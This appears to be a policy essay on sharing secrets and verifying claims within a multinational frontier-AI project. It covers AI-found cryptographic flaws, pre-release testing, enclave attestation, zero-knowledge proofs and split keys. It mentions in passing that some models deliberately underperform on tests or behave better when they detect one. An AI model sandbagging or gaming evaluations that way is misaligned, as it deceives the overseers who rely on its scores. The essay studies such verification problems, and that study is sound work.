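Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 Cap Table*, from a company that serves private investors, gives clearer terms for Google, which owned about 14% of Anthropic. Court documents reported in 2025 indicated that Google had no voting control, board seat or observer rights. Because Google builds its own frontier models, it is the AI industry's closest case to a rival member that owns a large share but has no right to attend board meetings. But Google kept its own research going and also earned money by selling Anthropic computing power, so a state that had closed its own frontier programme would want much more than Google received.

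Money can bring influence without formal rights. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, contrasts Anthropic's warnings about repressive governments with Abu Dhabi's part-ownership of the company. In a message to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Gulf investors could gain some soft power if the company came to expect their money in later funding rounds. A joint project that depended on a rival member for its next data centre would have the same problem, because its staff might find it hard to refuse that member's informal requests for information.

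### No single government above a joint project

The American rules work because one government has authority over the company. That government approves the outside directors, inspects their work, can impose any restriction it considers necessary to protect classified information, and can withdraw the company's clearance. BAE Systems, Inc. depends on classified American contracts and could lose much of its business without its clearance, so its British parent has a strong reason to obey the agreement even when nobody is checking.

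In a joint project, the host state could enforce such rules against the company and its staff. But the host would also be a member, so a Chinese director would see a competitor deciding what China could read. A committee of governments, like the one that oversees Urenco, would be fairer, but if its decisions had to be unanimous, a member that broke the rules could veto its own punishment. The founders would at least have to bar members from voting on their own cases.

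A joint project could also adapt the use of outside directors. According to GAO, foreign owners in the 1990s selected the American citizens who protected the secrets, and the Defense Department approved them. In a joint project, the host and the rival could each propose candidates from other countries, and each could reject the other's choices. These directors could read papers that the rival's representative was not allowed to see, and tell that representative whether the staff's account was honest. It might be hard to find people who understood frontier AI, satisfied both governments and had no stake in the result.

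Even a well-chosen group of outside directors could not punish a state. The project could stop a member's dividends, suspend its use of the models or keep money the member had deposited in advance. These penalties would deter a member only if it would lose more from them than the secrets were worth. A member that had copied the weights would no longer need the project's permission to use the model.

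## How governments shared dangerous AI findings in 2026

American clearance rules govern who may read existing secrets, but in 2026 AI models kept producing new ones, sometimes during routine tests, and companies and governments had to decide quickly whom to tell. The most serious case became public on 2 December, when the US government warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. By then the US government had also told Britain. The public learned that it should switch to newer encryption, but not which algorithms were weak or how anyone could attack them.

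### Who learned what

The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to the joint statement Anthropic (2026) published. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

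*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The officials worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

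The first public warning came on 2 December. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the centre had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called it new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). It is unclear whether British experts had studied the method or were relying on American assurances. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the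 prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment.

Some companies also got private briefings. Cloudflare, an American firm that carries a large share of web traffic, received one, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

| Recipient | When | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Talks from the summer | The companies' progress, and the weaknesses after researchers found them |
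| Britain's NCSC | By 3 December | Enough to call the discovery new and valid |
| Cloudflare | By 4 December | A private briefing |
| Operators of sensitive American networks | 2 December | Which encryption methods to remove and what to use instead |
| Everyone else | 2 to 5 December | The same published advice, and that some cryptography in use was weaker than experts had thought |

It is also unclear which other allies received a private briefing. China's government does not appear to have commented on the findings by 7 December. It could read the public warning the same day as everyone else, but by then the NSA had been discussing the subject with the companies for months.

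Those months matter because the NSA also spies on foreign governments. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did and kept quiet to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The American government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian argues that the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

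If a joint project made a similar discovery and was slow to tell a rival member, the rival would suspect the host of using the delay to read the rival's messages. The founders could require the project to warn every member on the same day. The warning could leave out the method, just as NATO's allies could plan for American warheads without learning how to build them.

### Advice that gave away a clue

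In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It directed them to the government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. For systems that could not yet use those standards, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance did not say anyone had broken the methods it wanted removed.

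An operator could follow all of this advice without knowing anything about the attack. The replacements already existed and used different mathematics, so recommending them revealed nothing about the weakness.

The NSA had flagged certain algorithms for removal. From these, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on an ordinary computer. Elliptic curves are one of the two main kinds of mathematics behind today's web encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common curve, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are far from practical. Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certain certificates based on P-256, according to CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’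 timeline on PQC migration* (2026).

No government has confirmed these guesses. If they are right, outsiders needed only about two days to work out roughly where the weakness was, and a foreign laboratory with a strong model would know where to start looking. China also has a defensive reason to look for the weakness, because SM2, its national standard for elliptic-curve encryption, uses a 256-bit curve too.

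The NSA may have accepted this risk because waiting was also dangerous. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they could break the encryption. Switching to better encryption does not protect messages they have already copied, so every month of delay adds to what they may eventually read.

The advice was also too vague to show how urgent the switch was. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline up to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC, which also knew about the discovery, kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. A company can replace its own encryption faster than a whole country can, which may explain much of the gap. But a bank with only the public warning could not tell whether to follow the companies' deadline or the NCSC's.

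Without details, people guessed. Prince advised assuming that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected, while Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories. Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the administration and the companies were coordinating their statements by 5 December to reduce alarm. Soghoian worries that a panicked switch to other cryptography could itself take important systems offline.

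### The PHP leak

Keeping a flaw secret until people can act on the warning is harder when nobody has a replacement ready. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that in October 2026 security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

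Word of the flaws had already leaked. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to find them before site owners could install the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation, so the known harm from the leak was mostly disruption.

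Even without a leak, the developers could not have kept the method secret for long, because anyone can compare the corrected code with the old version and see from the changed lines where the flaw was. The NSA, by contrast, could recommend post-quantum encryption without explaining what was wrong with the older kind. For a flaw like PHP's, the warning and the fix have to arrive together, and site owners have to install the fix quickly.

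A joint project would have more people to tell. If each person who knows about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, and they act independently, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred, which is not many for several governments and their technical advisers. So it would be sensible to tell the board in advance that a fix is coming, but describe the flaw only when the fix is ready. A director could reasonably object if a fix took months, because the systems of the state they represent would be exposed the whole time.

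### Why Anthropic published its lattice results

Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Someone with a good description of the grid can easily find the grid point nearest to a given position, but this is extremely hard with only a bad description. Structured lattices follow a repeating pattern, which makes keys smaller but may give an attacker something to exploit.

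One of the papers describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2¹⁰⁰. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe Anthropic's algorithm.) Such a reduction would be an enormous theoretical advance, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still be far too many for any computer.

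Anthropic showed its findings on lattice cryptography to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing them. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack Anthropic reported did not break the American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

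Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a general rule for what it publishes, but the two sets of findings were probably treated differently because of what an attacker would still need to use them. An attacker who read the lattice papers would still need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. The unpublished weaknesses affect algorithms already in use and, if Valsorda is right, an attacker could exploit them with an ordinary computer, so the method might be the main thing that attacker lacks.

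Publishing the lattice results also gave cryptographers time to respond before the whole world depended on the new standards. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had made a similar argument in July, when Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Green said there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was already choosing new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected any production system.

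Publication also lets outsiders check the work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack somewhat faster. The public has only the statements of the companies and two governments as evidence of the December weaknesses.

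Publishing one set of findings just before warning about another caused confusion. On Monday Anthropic cast doubt on the long-term safety of structured lattices, and on Wednesday the NSA urged people to adopt standards built on them. Many readers thought the two announcements were about the same discovery, and Whitehouse had to explain that they were "not in the same ballpark". A joint board could avoid some of this confusion by giving each finding a reference number and a short public description of what it affects, although a precise description would also help an attacker.

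### Goldwasser's argument and the NSA's request

That week, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser wrote in *Fortune* that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but should not slow down. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses and tell no one.

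Cryptographers also trust an algorithm largely because many people have tried and failed to break it. A pause on attacking algorithms would therefore make it harder to know whether the new standards are secure, just as everyone is adopting them.

The NSA reportedly asked for a pause anyway. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from 7 December in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has held back its cryptography research since October, Google nearly stopped its own in November, and OpenAI has also paused. These claims come from anonymous sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. If Anthropic did pause in October, the pause must have allowed some publication, because the company published the lattice papers afterwards.

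The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and whether to require the companies to show it any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

VandeHei reports that one reason for the request was American intelligence officials' fear that China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Goldwasser's argument does not fully answer this concern. China cannot steal discoveries the companies have not made, so a pause might delay China if American companies are well ahead and their security is poor, but it would do little if Chinese researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses themselves. The companies note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones. The American government also tried and failed in the 1990s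 to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs.

Goldwasser has the better case on research that tests the new standards, because defenders need the results before they finish switching. The case for a pause is stronger for attacks on older algorithms that everyone has agreed to replace, because defenders would learn little they could use from another attack.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this area. For an American company, that means the US government. A joint project that followed the same principle would let the host government decide when the other members learned that their encryption was weak.

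### Access to models before release

Governments can also learn about dangers by testing models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests models from several leading companies before release. It has no legal power to demand access to them, so it depends on the companies' agreement. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published a report on the results.

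Testers can get much more access than customers do. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described giving British and American testers versions of their models without the usual safeguards, along with unpublished details of how those safeguards worked. Neither described handing over model weights. The testers needed to learn what a model could do and whether its safeguards held, and they could learn both by sending it questions.

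The institute's findings can then become public advice. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk because two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, even though the testers had not planted a flaw in it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as connecting less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. A hospital's technicians can follow this advice without knowing how the models solved the test.

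Britain can publish a warning but cannot stop an American company from releasing a model. The American government seems to have more power over unreleased models but says less about what it finds. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines these models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

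China has had no such access to at least one of the models that worry it most. Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Chinese officials privately fear Mythos, a restricted model with strong hacking abilities. Other developers also limit who may use their strongest cyber tools. In September, OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers Astra's most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

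That month Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. A government that cannot test such a model has to judge the danger from what its developer and other governments publish, or from what its own spies find out, and it may well assume the worst.

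Giving a rival member the British institute's kind of access would help with that, but it would be much riskier than letting the member read test results. A tester given a version of the model without safeguards could use it to find previously unknown flaws in real software and take that knowledge home. The rival would then have much of what it might have wanted the model for, even if the project kept its weights and training recipe secret.

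## How a member can check a claim without seeing the secret

If a host will not let a rival experiment freely with an unguarded model, it is asking the rival to take its word about what the model can do. Uranium inspectors faced a similar problem at the first centrifuge plants. They had to confirm that a plant was not making bomb material, but the evidence was in halls full of machines whose design the owners wanted to hide.

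### Inspectors in the centrifuge hall

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA inspector recalls that Urenco at first kept inspectors out of its plant at Almelo. They could work outside the plant, but from there they could not give any assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

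In November 1980 Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. According to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, they took two and a half years to agree on an approach. The three Urenco partners argued among themselves for much of the first year. Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), which draws on government papers, found that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo. The wider group agreed on a list of practical measures without ever settling whether inspectors were supposed to look for undeclared activities.

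The result was "limited frequency unannounced access", which applies to plants with a declared enrichment level of 5% or less. Inspectors arrive without warning and can enter the centrifuge hall at short notice. An IAEA guide for plant designers suggests fixed routes that keep the centrifuge technology out of sight but let inspectors see the pipes. The operator may hang curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of an area would not protect the secret well enough. Sensitive design papers can stay on site in a store sealed by both the state and the IAEA, so that neither can open it without the other noticing.

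Inspectors can infer a lot about a centrifuge plant from its pipes. To make bomb material in a plant built for reactor fuel, an operator would have to connect the groups of centrifuges differently or send enriched uranium through them again. That could mean new pipework, extra valves, or extra places to attach a cylinder. The uranium in the pipes would also be more enriched, which a radiation detector can pick up from outside them. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes a go/no-go measurement that only confirms whether the gas is below 20% uranium-235. Since 1996 inspectors have also collected dust from the halls, because stray particles can show that someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. None of these methods reveals how the bearings work or what the rotors are made of.

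The IAEA guide acknowledges that the original approach had weaknesses, and that some plants could switch to highly enriched uranium faster than its designers had assumed. Visits to a declared hall also cannot reveal a second, undeclared plant. A joint AI project would have the same gap, since testing one model would not reveal a stronger one in another building.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose glossary of safeguards terms says that a state must agree to each inspector before the agency assigns them there. A joint project could likewise let the host reject particular experts, as long as it could not reject everyone a member proposed.

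### A device that shows only red or green

Warhead inspectors have a harder task, because almost everything they might measure is secret. If a country promises to dismantle a warhead, a foreign inspector needs to confirm that the container holds one. Radiation from the plutonium would help to show this, but a full reading would also reveal the exact mix of isotopes, which the owner may want to hide.

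An information barrier is a device that takes a full reading of an object, compares it with a limit agreed in advance, and displays only whether the object passes. Britain and Norway began developing one in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that their device checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold. In the version that Hoibraten (2011) describes, a green light meant the device had found fissile material and a red light meant it had not. The developers tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and, after improving its accuracy, on standard samples in 2014. In 2015 they still called it a research tool.

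The threshold has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could reset it after each reading would soon work out the exact ratio by halving the range each time.

Whoever builds the device could rig it. The host could make it show green for an empty box, and the inspectors could make it record the secret reading. Britain and Norway therefore agreed on a design, and each built a prototype. Another safeguard is to make several copies and let the inspectors take some of them apart. If the host supplies ten and has rigged five, inspectors who dismantle three at random have a 92% chance of finding at least one rigged device. They must choose which copies to dismantle before any copy has measured a warhead, because a used device might still hold the secret.

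Even checking the equipment can cause disputes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account of an exercise in which the inspectors thought they alone should check the equipment. The hosts wanted an equal say, since a badly handled check could make an honest country appear to be cheating.

In a British-Norwegian exercise in 2010, Norwegians played inspectors visiting a nuclear weapons site in an invented country. Their British hosts gave them no plans of the building and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. The inspectors did not learn enough to rule out that the host would fool the detector, so they never produced an inspection plan. A yes-or-no answer is of little use to people who know too little about the surroundings to tell how someone might fake it. In an AI project, a member's experts would need to know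 how the test computers connect to the rest of the building, even if they never learned how the staff had trained the model.

### Testing in a sealed room

The simplest AI counterpart is a room on the project's site where a member's own experts test the model. They bring questions written at home, so the staff cannot prepare the model for them. They type the questions into a terminal with no outside connection and score the answers. Then they leave their notes and devices behind and take home only a result in an agreed form, such as "the model solved 31 of 50 tasks".

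The host does not want the experts to leave the room with dangerous answers, and the experts do not want the host to see their questions, which show what their government fears or already knows. If the host runs the computers, it can probably read everything the experts type.

The experts will also remember some of what they see. A person cannot memorise a trillion weights, but can easily remember that a certain way of phrasing a request made the model much better at breaking into networks. The project could show the experts only the score rather than the individual answers, but then they could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken test.

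They also cannot tell by looking at a terminal which model is answering. The host could connect the terminal to a weaker or better-behaved model than the one it plans to release.

### Computers that sign for what they ran

Attested computing can detect a swapped model. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what happens inside. It also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing even one of a model's weights gives a completely different hash.

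Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test in which the developer never shows its weights and the auditor never shows its questions. It works like this:

1. The enclave starts up with a program that both sides have already inspected. The chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware.
2. Both sides check the signature and the hash, so they know which program is waiting for their files.
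3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the weights and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

After release, a second enclave can check that the model serving customers has the same hash as the one that took the test.

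Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on the graphics chip.

Newer chips have removed most of that slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models of up to 397 billion parameters on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-chosen settings, the protection slowed the models by about 1% to 3%. Together, the eight chips have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. Companies also offer enclaves commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026)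 gives the example of Microsoft, whose service publishes a list of approved models and software that customers can check, and adds that Anthropic has published its own technical approach.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they measured its speed but did not test whether the protection holds. One known gap, described in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), is that a customer using several linked Blackwell chips can verify the processor and the chips, but not yet the software that manages the links between them or the routes the data takes.

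A host with physical access to the machines is a more serious problem. In October 2025 researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 worth of equipment to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from an up-to-date Intel system. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what the machine ran. In a joint project the suspected cheat would own the building, so the members couldn't rely on the cloud companies' argument that few criminals get inside their data centres. They could put the test server in a third country, or in a locked cage under both sides' seals, the way design papers are kept at an enrichment plant.

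Everyone also has to trust the company that made the chip. For a Chinese director this would usually mean Intel, Nvidia or Amazon, all American. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on a signature from a maker it trusts. But the weights would then be only as safe as the weakest enclave, and an American host would be very unlikely to load them into a Chinese one.

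*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that using enclaves to prove that a developer had trained, tested and released the same model was one to four years away. It left open whether this would require new chips or whether existing ones could be made secure enough.

A genuine signature shows which test ran on which model, but not whether the test was any good. Some models also deliberately underperform on tests, and an enclave would still sign the misleading score.

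### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a cryptographic proof, a member can rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chipmaker. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side convinces the other that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a specific secret model gets a given score on a given test.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for language models. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the developer from changing them later. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and sends back the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The score can measure how well the model predicts text or, for a safety check, how strongly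 it favours refusing a set of harmful requests.

Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations in the model, measured separately, on a text of 512 tokens, about a page.

If the time to produce a proof grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need nearly three hours a page. That would be acceptable for a test with short answers. But a model looking for flaws in software may read and write a million tokens on one task. At that rate, the proof would take more than seven months on the same equipment. More machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

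Liang and colleagues prove a result but not how the developer trained the model. A member might also want proof about the training, for example that the staff did not train the model on instructions for making weapons. This is much harder because the proof has to cover every training step. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each step of training VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

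Checking samples of the training is more practical. The project saves the model at regular intervals and records a hash each time. The member picks some intervals at random, and an enclave repeats the training between the two saved versions and compares the hashes. The member never sees the data or the recipe. Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and the staff have falsified ten. Checking 50 at random would catch the falsification only about 40% of the time, and the member would need to check about 200 to catch it 90% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against a largely invented record but can easily miss one short burst of forbidden training. Small rounding differences between chips can also change the hash even when the record is accurate, so the staff would have to make the training exactly repeatable.

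Developers have shown that they can run a frontier-scale model inside an enclave at nearly full speed, but not that they can train one that way. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed training by 10% to 13%, but they tested models of about 40 billion parameters on a single server. A frontier training run links many thousands of chips across many servers. Proofs have covered models of up to 13 billion parameters. There is no public example of a developer using any of these methods to convince a distrustful government of a claim about a frontier model.

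### Splitting the key to the weights

Forethought's plan gives each of its nine founding members part of the encrypted weights to keep the host from taking the model for itself. Two-thirds of the founders, or six, would have to agree to unlock the weights.

The plan does not name a method. The usual approach is to encrypt the weights with one short key and split the key, with a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, but with only one point the line could cross the vertical axis anywhere. In the same way, six points fix a curve of the form

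f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where k is the key and the other coefficients are random. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of them can work out the curve and read off k. Five founders together learn nothing about it, because every possible key still fits their points. (In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

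The United States could not unlock the weights alone. It also could not stop the others from unlocking them, since any six of the remaining eight founders would be enough. Any four founders could block the unlocking by refusing to take part.

This does not match the plan's voting rules. Releasing a model's weights would need two-thirds of both the votes and the founders, and the United States would hold at least 52% of the votes. The other founders could therefore never approve a release without American consent, but they could still carry one out. The designers could fix this by requiring an American share plus any five of the other eight. The United States could then keep the weights locked permanently, though it could already block their release by voting.

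Splitting the key protects only stored copies. To answer a question, a computer has to use the decrypted weights, and Asad and Grunseid note that without an enclave, anyone with enough control over the machine can read them from its memory. A popular model answers questions all day, so the host's data centres would always contain decrypted copies. The host's computers would also have produced the weights, so unless training took place in an enclave, someone could have made a copy before the founders divided the key.

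Enclaves could narrow this gap by collecting six shares, rebuilding the key and decrypting the weights without showing them to the host. The protection would depend on the same hardware that TEE.fail broke into. Split keys work better for models that nobody is using, such as one the board has held back as too dangerous.

### A worked vote on releasing a model that finds flaws

*This example is an illustration, and all its details and numbers are invented.*

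The project has a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. During testing it found 40 flaws that nobody knew about, some of them in widely used products. The staff want to sell access to vetted security companies, with safeguards that block requests to attack other people's systems. The board will vote in three weeks.

Four people follow the decision. A full director represents a close ally of the host, and a second director represents a rival member. A cleared delegate, an engineer from a third country whom both the host and the rival have accepted, may see evidence that the rival's director may not. An observer represents a small state and has no vote, but American investment law recognises that people without a vote can still learn a great deal.

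On the same day, the project sends all four the model's hash and a notice that it has found serious flaws and that repairs are on the way. Only the companies that have to fix the products receive the details.

The rival's experts then write two tests at home. One has 200 programs with hidden flaws, and the other has 200 requests from pretend attackers. The delegate reads both tests, and an enclave runs them. The model finds 170 of the flaws and helps none of the attackers.

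| Participant | What they receive | How they could be deceived | What they could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full director | The staff's full safety case, all test scores, known weaknesses in the safeguards, and objections from staff | The staff choose easy tests, or the model behaves better because it detects a test | Weaknesses in the safeguards, before anyone has fixed them |
| Cleared delegate | The rival's tests and the model's answers, read in a sealed room | The host swaps the model and forges the chip's signature | Remembered ways to draw out the ability, or a real flaw seen in an answer |
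| Rival's director | The two scores, the delegate's answers to agreed questions, and the date of the repairs | The delegate is careless or bribed, or the host keeps a second model | That the ability exists, how strong it is, and when the model will come out |
| Observer | The agenda, the notice, the overall result and the open part of the discussion | The papers leave things out, and the observer has no right to question the staff | What worries the members and how they are likely to vote |

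The two scores reveal very little by themselves. Each is a number from 0 to 200, which carries less than eight bits of information, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up trillions of bits. But the rival could misuse the test by replacing some of the invented programs with real ones, such as the control software for another country's power grid, and learning from the score whether the model had found a way to break into them. To guard against this, the delegate reads the tests first, and the board should limit how many tests a member can run.

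A perfect score on the attack requests also doesn't prove that the model always refuses. A model that helped with 1% of such requests would still have a 13% chance of refusing all 200 in the test. With 1,000 requests, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, so the rival's director should ask for the longer test. The enclave can run it without revealing any more to the rival's experts.

Staff who disagree with the release may know best what the tests missed. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel through which technical staff can object to a safety decision and stay anonymous by having a stand-in argue for them. In a joint project, the delegate should receive these objections too. Otherwise the host's staff could doubt the model's safety without the rival finding out.

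The rival's director votes for release on condition that the repairs are issued first. On the day of release, the delegate checks that the hash of the model on sale matches the hash from the test. If the staff have made even a small correction since the test, the hashes will differ and the enclave will have to repeat it.

The host could pass all of these checks and still give its intelligence service a copy without safeguards. To catch that, the rival would need to know where every copy of the model runs and what the host's other data centres are being used for, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium across a whole country. A host that used some of those data centres for military work would probably refuse to share that information.
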